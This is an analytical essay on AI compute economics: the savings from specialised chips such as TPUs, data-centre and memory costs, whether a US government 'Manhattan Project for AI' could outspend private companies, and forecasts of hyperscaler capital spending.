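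## How much time can specialised chips buy?

Whoever replaced those chips would at least get far more computing power for the same money. Cheaper compute lets companies stay on trend for longer before they reach a given spending limit, and Carey's outer limit of ten years depended on hardware that cut costs 1,000-fold. The time gained from a one-off saving is:

years gained = log(cost reduction) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of spending)

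Suppose a developer has to triple its spending on compute every year, and the price of compute suddenly halves. Its spending falls by half and then resumes tripling each year, so it returns to the old level after log 2 ÷ log 3 = 0.63 years. The developer therefore reaches every higher spending level just under eight months later than it would have without the price cut.

| Yearly growth in spending | Cost halves | Cost falls 2.5-fold | Cost falls 1,000-fold |
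|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (OpenAI's compute spending) | 7.6 months | 10 months | 6.3 years |
| 2.4-fold (cost of the largest training runs) | 9.5 months | 13 months | 7.9 years |
| 1.7-fold (hyperscalers' capital expenditure) | 16 months | 21 months | 13 years |

Yearly improvements instead slow the growth in spending. If compute quadruples every year, spending reaches 100 times its starting level in 4.1 years when price-performance improves 1.3-fold annually, and in 4.7 years when it improves 1.49-fold. The faster improvement adds seven months, and would add more if the spending limit were higher. The tripling in the table already includes ordinary progress in chips, so only gains beyond that add time.

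### What makes a chip specialised

AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. A general-purpose processor devotes much of its silicon to handling varied instructions, while an AI chip has matrix units designed for this multiplication. A matrix unit is a grid of small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Each circuit passes numbers to its neighbour, so the chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. Multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices takes 128 operations for every number fetched. With 256 × 256 matrices it takes 256, so the chip can do twice as many operations with the same amount of data.

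Google made this change in its sixth-generation TPU. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that the larger grids gave the chip twice the peak speed of the TPU v5p at significantly lower power. Both chips had a similar area of silicon and used the same manufacturing process, so the improvement came from design.

AI chips also save work by using shorter numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten the formats further.

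High-bandwidth memory keeps the matrix units supplied with numbers. Designers also leave out circuits that AI doesn't need, such as those for drawing graphics or for very precise calculations.

Nvidia's AI chips were developed from graphics chips, but they are now specialised in most of the same ways as Google's TPUs, with matrix units, short number formats and high-bandwidth memory. A company that switches from Nvidia's chips to TPUs therefore can't repeat the large gain that came from leaving general-purpose processors.

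### How quickly does compute get cheaper?

For years the usual estimate was the one in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). Epoch AI has measured faster improvement since 2023, at 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. This newer method divides the total performance of all the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, so widely sold chips count for more.

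That growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Starting the calculation in a different year could give a very different long-run rate, and anything from 30% to 50% a year seems defensible.

A 1,000-fold improvement takes 26 years at 30% a year and 17 years at 49%. Carey imagined a gain of that size on top of the normal trend, but no chip on sale comes close. Google's TPU v6e, the best value in Epoch AI's data for late 2025, offered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300.

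Epoch AI names better chip designs, denser transistors and shorter number formats as the main sources of progress, but doesn't say how much each contributed. A rough estimate is possible for number formats. Epoch AI counts bit-operations by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value, so shorter numbers alone don't raise the count. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 37 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016.

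A 37-fold gain is 5.2 doublings. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers adds two more, and going to 4-bit adds three. Shorter number formats therefore account for roughly 30% to 35% of the doublings since 2016, and manufacturing and design account for the rest. Over nine years, the shorter formats contributed gains of 17% to 26% a year, but that source of improvement has nearly run out. Denser transistors and better designs can keep delivering gains, but each new manufacturing process needs expensive new equipment.

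### Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin

Google put its first TPUs into production in 2016, three years after concluding that AI would otherwise force it to double its number of data centres. Today the main attraction of specialised chips is price. Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 80% on its B200 chip, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. At that production cost, the margin implies a price of about $32,000.

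Nvidia has to pay for its research and software out of this margin, so it isn't all profit. Epoch AI also thinks Nvidia's actual margin is lower, because the company sells most Blackwell chips as part of larger systems. But the margin is still large enough to give a big customer a reason to design its own chips.

Google and Amazon pay suppliers to make their chips and keep the designer's margin. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 each cost about $4,000, compared with $25,000 for an H100. The TPU has about 93% of an H100's computing power and the Trainium2 about 67%, so both are far cheaper for the same amount of computing.

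These figures make the two companies' chips look cheaper than they are, because they leave out the salaries of Google's and Amazon's chip designers and any profit the companies make by renting the chips out. The Trainium figures are also the least certain in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which had to rely on indirect evidence for them.

The two cheap chips, the TPU v6e and Trainium2, have only slightly lowered the industry's average costs. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $3 billion on them, or 5% of the total, which raised average performance per dollar by about 7%. Most of the recent improvement came from Nvidia's newer chips.

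However, Google's share is growing quickly. If worldwide sales stayed on trend, they would have been about 8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and Broadcom's TPU shipments, at 2 million, would be a quarter of that. Broadcom's total AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third financial quarter, up 221% in a year, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip (CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

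Broadcom also takes a substantial margin, and outside customers pay more than Google does. Patel and colleagues valued Anthropic's first 400,000 TPUv7 chips at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 a chip. That is still less than the implied price of a B200 without a rack. The two chips have similar computing power, so Anthropic saves money, but the saving is much smaller than the sixfold price difference between a TPU v6e and an H100.

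### What does switching to TPUs save?

A fairer comparison covers the whole cost of owning and running each chip. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a TPUv7 cost Google about 44% less than an Nvidia GB200, and that a customer renting from Google could pay up to 30% less. The TPU's peak speed is about 10% lower, so Google gets about 1.6 times as much peak speed per dollar (0.9 ÷ 0.56), and its customers get up to 1.3 times as much.

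*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), published in September 2026, measured how the open model Qwen3.5 performed on TPUv7s and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, using 8-bit numbers throughout. When many users shared each system and each user received 20 tokens a second, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. It was only 5% faster, so nearly all of this advantage came from its lower hourly cost. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU and $0.222 on the B200.

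| Comparison | TPU's advantage per dollar | Time gained if spending triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed against GB200, at Google's own cost | 1.6-fold | 5 months |
| Peak speed against GB200, at a renter's lowest likely cost | 1.3-fold | 3 months |
| Measured against B200, 20 tokens a second per user | 1.5-fold | 4.5 months |
| Measured against B200, 100 tokens a second per user | 1.2-fold | 2 months |

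Ibarra and colleagues had help from Google's engineers, and specialists had spent hundreds of hours adapting the software to this one model. Most developers would have to do similar work, although Anthropic already employs former Google engineers who know TPUs well. At the setting where the TPU did best, users also waited 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.75 on the B200.

Nvidia still has two important advantages. Its chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which the TPUv7 can't do, though this lowers quality somewhat. Its systems can also use separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers, a method Google uses internally but hasn't fully optimised for outside customers. At middling response times, a GB300 system using this method performed about 30% better per dollar than TPUs without it. At the fastest and slowest response times, the two were competitive.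 Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to close the gap within months.

A company might save money without using TPUs. Patel and colleagues calculate that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia chips by about 30% because it could threaten to buy from Google. They think Nvidia protects its position by investing in developers instead of lowering its prices. The 30% figure overstates the saving, because Nvidia receives shares in return for its investment. Even a full 30% saving would extend OpenAI's compute growth by about four months.

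### The rest of the data centre

In Epoch AI's model, servers account for 60% of a data centre's yearly cost, or about $5.1 billion of the $8.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. The other $3.4 billion covers networks, buildings, power equipment and running costs. If a supplier gave the servers away, the total would fall by a factor of 2.5. If spending tripled every year, it would return to its original level in ten months.

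Removing Nvidia's margin would achieve less. Even if Nvidia's chips made up the entire cost of the servers, an 80% price cut would reduce the site's yearly cost by a little less than half, from $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion. This would buy about seven months.

In another Epoch AI estimate of construction costs, computer hardware accounts for $30 billion of a $44 billion site. On those figures, free hardware would cut the up-front cost to about a third, so the limit changes slightly but still applies.

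Energy efficiency can get past this limit. A cheaper chip leaves the $3.4 billion unchanged, but a chip that does twice as much with the same electricity doubles the site's compute, which spreads all the site's costs over twice as much work.

| Change | Yearly cost of the site | Relative compute | Cost per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion | 1 | $8.5 billion |
| Free servers | $3.4 billion | 1 | $3.4 billion |
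| Twice the compute per watt, same server bill | $8.5 billion | 2 | $4.3 billion |
| Four times the compute per watt, same server bill | $8.5 billion | 4 | $2.1 billion |
| Twice the compute per watt, server bill doubles | $13.6 billion | 2 | $6.8 billion |

The last row shows that the savings depend on how chips are priced. If chipmakers charge twice as much for a chip that is twice as efficient, the buyer saves only on the building and electricity, and costs cannot fall by more than 40% this way. In practice, the chips needed to fill a gigawatt have cost roughly the same from one generation to the next, because performance per watt and performance per dollar have improved at similar rates.

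Efficiency matters mainly because it gets more computing out of an expensive building and a scarce power connection. It saves little on electricity, which costs only about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. That figure rests on Epoch AI's assumptions that the computers run at 71% of full power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

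Epoch AI gives two rates at which leading chips become more efficient. One is about 40% a year, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year. Either rate helps, but is far too slow to offset a fourfold annual increase in compute.

An older version of Epoch AI's cost model gives a rough idea of how much one generation of chips can lower the cost of compute. The yearly cost per megawatt was $10.8 million for H100 servers and $8.5 million for GB200s. A megawatt of GB200s also provides about 1.75 times as much computing power, so the cost per unit of compute fell 2.2-fold. Some of that fall came from updated prices and from modelling a larger site. The spending trend also already includes progress of this kind.

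### Memory, rents and shorter lives

Memory costs are reducing the savings from better processors. Memory's share of the component costs of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor's share stayed at about 13% (Epoch AI). Halving the processor's cost would therefore cut total component costs by less than 7%. Chip designers' total spending on components rose by about $30 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

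Memory is already scarce, so its price could well rise, which would increase chip costs by a larger percentage for Google and Amazon than for Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's B200 contains about $2,900 of memory. If the price of memory doubled, the chip would cost 45% more to make, but Nvidia could pass on the whole increase by raising its price 9%. Google and Amazon buy their chips at prices much closer to the manufacturing cost, so the same increase would be a much larger fraction of what they pay.

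Developers that rent their compute may not benefit from cheaper chips at all. During a shortage, chip owners can keep the savings, because plenty of customers will pay the old price. The 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 set a renter back by about three months, roughly the time it could gain by switching from Nvidia's chips to rented TPUs.

Very fast progress in chips also raises costs by making the ones a company already owns obsolete sooner. If computers last only three years, a site's yearly cost rises about 1.5-fold, and new chips would have to make compute at least 1.5 times cheaper to offset the increase. So far, leading chips have remained useful for longer than three years. Epoch AI found that developers were still publishing frontier models trained on a chip design a median of 3.9 years after its release.

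### More agents from the same compute

Chips have improved much faster at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

Running agents depends heavily on memory, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, together with stored information about the conversation so far. Agents often work on very long tasks, and SemiAnalysis notes that the stored information can fill the fast memory, forcing operators to move some of it to slower memory. More memory and faster links between chips can therefore raise output a lot, even if the chips do arithmetic no faster.

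During training, a chip can process many tokens at once and use each number it fetches from memory many times. Training speed is therefore usually limited by arithmetic, so the 2.6-fold figure is a better guide to training capacity. Some training also generates a lot of text, as when a model learns from many attempts at the same problem, and that part would benefit from better memory too.

The gap between chip generations can be very large. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. On this test, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300 system, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. Per megawatt, the figures are 61,400 and 2,600. These are the manufacturer's own comparisons and use one large model, so the 1.8-fold gain for all the world's chips is much safer for planning.

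This kind of progress helps developers most by increasing what they can sell. If a developer splits its compute evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, it might now run 1.8 times as many agents on the same machines. If demand stayed the same, it could move 22% of its total compute from inference to research. Research would then have 43% more compute for the same money, which equals about four months of growth if spending triples yearly.

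While customers are still waiting for capacity, a developer is more likely to sell the extra output. At unchanged prices, its revenue from those machines would rise by almost 80%. If competition pushed prices down by 43%, it would earn the same revenue as before while running nearly twice as many agents.

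## Could a government outspend the companies?

A government can tax, borrow and run a programme at a loss for as long as voters and lawmakers allow, whereas a company can keep buying compute only while customers or investors pay for it. Estimates of how much a government might spend on AI usually start from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon. Each cost the United States about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. Private companies now spend several times that share of GDP on AI.

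### How large were the Manhattan Project and Apollo?

Published figures for the two programmes vary a lot. Carey puts the Manhattan Project at 1% of GDP and Apollo at about 0.5%, while Berg and Ho (2025), in the Epoch AI essay *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put them at 0.4% and 0.8%.

Carey's 1% figure is the Manhattan Project's total cost over three years, about $2 billion, as a share of a single year's GDP. Spread evenly over the three years, the cost was about 0.3% of GDP a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts spending in the peak year at 0.4% of GDP. It dates the peak to 1946 and Brookings dates it to 1944, but American GDP was similar in both years.

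Carey's Apollo figure covers a single year, 1966, but counts all of NASA, which received $4.5 billion, or 0.55% of GDP. Apollo received $3.0 billion of that, or just under 0.4% of GDP. Berg and Ho's 0.8% also covers the whole agency and probably comes from a broader measure of its spending. lovemoney (2022), a personal finance site, puts NASA's peak at $5.9 billion, which is about 0.7% of 1966 GDP.

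| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1.9 billion to the end of 1945; $2.2 billion to 1946 | $19.4 billion to $25.8 billion |
| Total cost compared with one year's GDP | Nearly 1% | 2.4% to 3.2% |
| Peak year compared with that year's GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The higher Apollo total, from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead.

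The peak year is the fairer comparison for annual spending on AI. With US GDP at about $32 trillion, 0.4% is roughly $130 billion a year. Carey wanted a ceiling for a single experiment, so using a project's total cost was reasonable, but using Apollo's total cost would have given a ceiling much higher than 1%.

Like today's data-centre boom, the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on construction. Nearly three quarters went on plant (Wellerstein 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, received 4%.

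After the Manhattan Project, the United States spent far more on nuclear weapons. Carey's notes include an estimate that these weapons took 30% of the defence budget on average between 1947 and 1952, and that defence reached 15% of GDP in 1952. Multiplying the two gives 4.5% of GDP, or about $1.4 trillion today. That overstates the average for the period, since defence spending was much lower before the Korean War, but it shows that a frightened government can spend a much larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project took.

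### AI investment as a share of GDP

*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, an analysis for Epoch AI (Juniewicz, 2026), estimates that AI-related investment inside the United States was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is already twice the peak-year share of either historical programme. Juniewicz adds up data-centre construction, networking equipment and business spending on computers above its 2015 to 2022 trend. Including ordinary computing, the total is about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of 0.7% before the boom.

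Her estimate covers only private investment and leaves out sites abroad, even when American companies build them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending about $840 billion a year worldwide, equal to 2.6% of US GDP. Including Oracle, SpaceX and other builders would bring the total close to 3%.

This second figure is better for judging whether a government could outspend the companies, even though it isn't a share of American output, because the companies can use chips in any country. To match the four companies alone, the United States would have to spend more than six times the share of GDP that it spent at the peak of either programme.

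### What could a national project buy?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated what an American "Manhattan Project for AI" could achieve, without recommending or predicting one. They assumed that the government would start the project, combine the companies' AI resources and spend the same share of GDP as Apollo or the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Their larger budget, 0.8% of GDP, came to $244 billion a year for three years.

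| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend 80% of the budget on hardware | $195 billion a year |
| Buy for three years while price-performance improves 1.3-fold annually | As much hardware as $779 billion would buy at first-year prices |
| Multiply by 2.2 × 10^10 16-bit operations a second per dollar | 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second, or about 17 million H100-equivalents |
| Train for 100 days with 8-bit numbers, at 40% of peak speed | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

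Berg and Ho's second method starts with the chips that American buyers already had, worth about $99 billion, and adds expected purchases of about $230 billion a year. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run on these chips would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and chose 2 × 10^29 as their headline figure. Under the table's assumptions about speed and number format, the run would perform 1.8 × 10^29 operations, so the headline figure fits their method better than the higher one.

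A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 500 times as much compute as Grok 3's and would be an estimated two years or so ahead of the existing trend.

Their power estimate looks too low. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and argue that the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants planned for 2027 could supply it. But that figure follows from their assumptions only if chips running at 40% of peak arithmetic speed also draw 40% of full power. Epoch AI assumes in its cost model that servers draw 71% of full power on average. At that level the project would need about 13 gigawatts, and at full power it would need 18.5 gigawatts.

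Berg and Ho suggest that the government could enlarge the data centre at Abilene by taking over about 2% of Texas's generating capacity. With the higher power figures, it would need 6% to 10%. Spreading the run over several sites would make this easier, but power could delay the project more than Berg and Ho expected.

### Most of the gain comes from pooling

In the second method, the government adds hardly any money, since Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend the $230 billion a year on hardware anyway. The project gets ahead because one organisation controls all the chips.

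Berg and Ho calculate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, worth about a year of progress. The other year seems to come mainly from using a larger share of the chips for a single run.

Pooling is a one-off gain, after which the project's compute could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips.

It would also have costs that the $244 billion leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year, so taking all their chips for 100 days would cost them roughly $30 billion in revenue. Other cloud customers would lose service too. The government would probably have to compensate the chips' owners, some of whom need that income to repay lenders.

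Berg and Ho acknowledge other difficulties. Developers usually run a series of experiments before attempting a much larger training run, and these take time even when money is plentiful. GPT-4.5, for instance, took longer and needed more human effort than OpenAI expected. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips just when the government wanted them most.

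### How the estimate looks in late 2026

The companies' spending has since outgrown the project's budget. Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, nearly as much as the government would spend in a year on the project Berg and Ho describe.

Suppose the government spent $244 billion in 2027 without taking over anyone's chips. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it could build 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, enough for about 10 million H100-equivalents if chips keep becoming more efficient. On recent trends, manufacturers would sell about 75 million H100-equivalents that year. The government would get roughly 13% of them, making it one large customer among several.

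A project with the authority to pool private chips would be bigger than Berg and Ho estimated. If sales stay on trend, manufacturers will have sold about 125 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If American companies own 70% of these, and 60% to 80% of those are installed and running, the project would have 53 million to 70 million. A 100-day run would then reach 3.6 to 4.8 × 10^29 FLOP, around twice the headline estimate, though supplying the electricity would be proportionally harder.

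So as private spending rises, a government's budget matters less and its authority over companies matters more.

### What a state can do that a company can't

The Defense Production Act lets the president require American suppliers to fill government orders before private ones. Companies can offer suppliers more money, but they can't require this priority. Berg and Ho note that officials used the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project relied on a similar priority rating. They suggest using it to give an AI project priority for power equipment and to requisition electricity from existing plants.

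Governments can also borrow more cheaply than companies, but this helps little with chips. If a company pays 6% interest and the government 4%, the government's annual payments are only 5% lower on a five-year loan for chips, but 24% lower on a 40-year loan for a power plant. Cheap public credit is therefore most useful for power stations and transmission lines.

Federal guarantees could go further. The federal government has a much broader source of income than Broadcom or Google, so a slump in AI would weaken its guarantees less. It can also speed up its own environmental reviews.

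Finally, a government can pay for something that will never make a profit. The Manhattan Project's managers first estimated that it would cost about $148 million from 1942 to 1944, but it eventually cost $2.2 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders essentially gave the War Department a "blank check" in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the work. Congress seems very unlikely to do this for AI in peacetime.

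### What has Washington done so far?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. The Department of Energy compared AI to the Manhattan Project several times in 2025. The Genesis Mission is the closest existing programme, but the $5 billion committed to its expansion is about 2% of one year's budget in Berg and Ho's plan.

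Federal lending has been larger, and most of it supports electricity supply. In June 2026 the administration announced $17.5 billion in loans towards ten large nuclear reactors, citing demand from data centres (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*). The loans will pay for components that take a long time to make, not for construction. Construction could begin by 2030 and operation in the mid-2030s. The country's last two large reactors, which have the same design, opened years late and billions of dollars over budget.

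Other loans should help sooner. In July the government finalised $3.26 billion for roughly 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). In October it announced $10.1 billion for the power companies Constellation and Alliant (Walton, 2026, *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW*). Part of this could raise the output of existing plants, without the need for a new site. Constellation's share, up to $5 billion, was still conditional.

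These three announcements add up to about $31 billion. The department's energy lender has around $250 billion available, according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects Favored by Trump*. Even if it lent all of that for AI's electricity, the total would equal less than four months of the four largest companies' capital expenditure. But public credit helps most with power supply.

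Politicians have also discussed having the government own part of the AI companies. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that leading developers each give 5% of their shares to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House.

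In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). According to Fortune (2026), the bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and a seven-member commission would represent the public's interest in them.

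Neither plan would automatically pay for any compute. A 5% stake in Anthropic was worth about $48 billion at its May valuation, but the company would receive no cash if it gave those shares away. Taking half of a company could even make it harder for the company to raise private money, because new investors would expect a smaller share of the profits.

A public stake could still give officials a financial reason to approve projects quickly, or to rescue a developer that couldn't pay its debts. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects to public ownership partly because it ties the public interest to corporate profits and share prices.

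### Budgets, debt and the same suppliers

Congress controls research and defence spending through annual appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President’s FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context*. This discretionary spending is under 6% of GDP. Matching the four companies' spending would take almost half of it, unless Congress raised taxes, borrowed more or cut pensions and health care.

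The federal government could borrow on that scale, but it would be hard to sustain. The Congressional Budget Office projected in February 2026 that federal debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP to 120% by 2036. Borrowing another 2.6% of GDP each year would more than double that increase.

An agency that depends on yearly funding votes also struggles to make the long commitments that chipmakers and builders want. It can sign long contracts, but a later Congress may not provide all the money. Political changes can also weaken an agency's ability to manage large projects. NASA lost about one in five of its employees in 2025, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*.

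Public procurement has been slow even at a much smaller scale, as the wait for Argonne's Equinox machine shows. Leasing a machine, as Oak Ridge did with Lux, is quicker but leaves the government dependent on the industry it might want to outspend.

More money also can't overcome the shortage of chips, because the government would buy from the same factories as the companies, many of them abroad. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Defense Production Act can require American suppliers to fill government orders first, but it can't compel a factory in South Korea or Taiwan to produce more. If the government outbid private buyers for a fixed supply, prices would rise and the companies would get fewer chips, with little gain in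 total compute.

### Could a government keep going longer?

Carey thought the US government could stay on the 2018 trend for a year or more after companies had to stop. The best argument for this today is that a government doesn't have to convince investors. If a fall in AI revenue frightened lenders, companies would have to cut their orders, while a government that considered AI essential to its security could keep buying, perhaps at lower prices. The US spent very heavily on nuclear weapons for decades, though they produced no revenue.

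Most of the historical evidence suggests that a government would not sustain such high spending for long. Funding for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo rose and fell quickly. Apollo's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and The Planetary Society describes the spending as unsustainable. Unlike AI, both programmes also had a single clear goal, and reaching it gave the government an obvious reason to stop.

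The energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s may be a closer comparison. Its intended customers were private businesses, as with most AI, and the government had several goals that sometimes conflicted. Spending peaked at only 0.1% of GDP. When oil became cheaper in the 1980s, political support weakened, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which was meant to support projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986.

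Companies also earn money from their data centres, which helps pay for the next ones. Carey's comparison of budgets left out this advantage. A government that trained models only for its own use would have to fund every expansion from taxes or debt. It could sell access to its machines, but it would then depend on the same customers as the companies.

Even a commitment on the scale of the early Cold War wouldn't sustain the recent growth for long. If the United States devoted 4.5% of GDP to AI, it would spend about $1.4 trillion a year, 1.7 times what the four largest companies now spend. Their spending has been growing about 1.7-fold a year, so the government could pay for about one more year of growth from today's level. After that, it could hold spending steady for longer than nervous investors might, and its compute would keep growing as chips improved, but more slowly.

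## How long can private firms keep pace?

Rapidly growing costs limit companies as well as governments. Carey's 2018 method, which divides the gap between current costs and a spending ceiling by the growth rate of costs, gives a first estimate of how long companies can keep pace.

### The 2018 calculation with 2026 figures

Carey started from the cost of one experiment. A developer's whole compute bill is a better starting point now, because the same chips run experiments, train models and serve customers. The table starts from the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend in 2026. It shows how long that bill could keep tripling, or grow by 70% a year like the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, before reaching each of three possible ceilings.

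| Ceiling on yearly spending | If the bill triples every year | If it grows 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $320 billion (1% of US GDP, the share Carey allowed the government) | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| $730 billion (2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) | 2.4 years | 5.1 years |
| $3 trillion (a little under 3% of the world's output) | 3.7 years | 7.7 years |

A bill that kept tripling every year would pass even the highest ceiling in early 2030, while one that grew 70% a year would pass it in early 2034.

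However, increasing budgets by 70% a year would not sustain the fourfold annual growth in compute that OpenAI achieved from 2023 to 2025. At recent rates of improvement in price-performance, it would buy only 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute each year, while tripling the budget would buy 3.9 to 4.5 times as much.

Other developers' spending also counts towards the same ceilings. Anthropic's compute now costs about $40 billion a year. If both companies' bills tripled each year, their combined spending would reach $730 billion in 1.9 years, compared with 2.4 years for the other company alone.

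### Yearly bills and construction costs

The $730 billion ceiling is more generous than it looks, because a yearly compute bill differs from the capital expenditure behind it. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build but adds only about $8.5 billion to a developer's yearly bill. Each extra dollar on the bill therefore requires about $4.50 of construction, most of it before the developer can use the site.

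| Billions of dollars | OpenAI's bill if it triples | Construction for that year's increase | Bill at 70% growth | Construction for that year's increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 150 | 450 | 85 | 160 |
| 2028 | 450 | 1,340 | 145 | 270 |
| 2029 | 1,350 | 4,020 | 246 | 450 |
| 2030 | 4,050 | 12,070 | 418 | 770 |

These figures assume that OpenAI rents capacity at cost. If the providers earned a margin like AWS's, the same payments would fund up to two fifths less construction.

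OpenAI could take over chips that other companies use now, but only until it had most of them. Tripling in 2027 is conceivable, but a second tripling in 2028 would still take $800 billion to $1.3 trillion of new data centres for one developer, a much larger building boom than anyone is planning. On the slower path, OpenAI wouldn't need construction on that scale until 2030.

### What do analysts expect companies to spend?

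Moody's expects the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to rise from $800 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce forecasts over $1.5 trillion for 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Its total excludes CoreWeave but includes four Chinese companies.

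Analysts expect growth in hyperscalers' capital spending almost to stop after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a total of $5.3 trillion still to be spent by 2030, so it probably draws on much the same consensus.

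Goldman Sachs expects a gentler slowdown. Its *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) projects that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Earlier technology booms peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP.

If annual spending stayed flat at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion, it would be close to what the companies could eventually fund from their own cash flow. Moody's puts the six companies' cash flow after dividends at $644 billion for the year to June 2026. If that grew 23% a year, it would reach $1.2 trillion in the year to June 2029, which fits S&P's forecast that free cash flow will recover in 2029.

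Existing contracts make a sudden stop in spending unlikely in 2027. By the middle of 2026 the five hyperscalers had committed to $2.8 trillion of future spending, including $1 trillion for data-centre leases that hadn't started. But Christopher Wood, an analyst at Jefferies, thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Jefferies says a slowdown could begin in the credit market, because investors are already less willing to finance AI projects.

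### How good have the forecasts been?

Spending growth hasn't faded during this boom, though analysts have expected it to several times. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, they forecast growth of about 20% for the year, but spending rose by more than 50% each time, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025).

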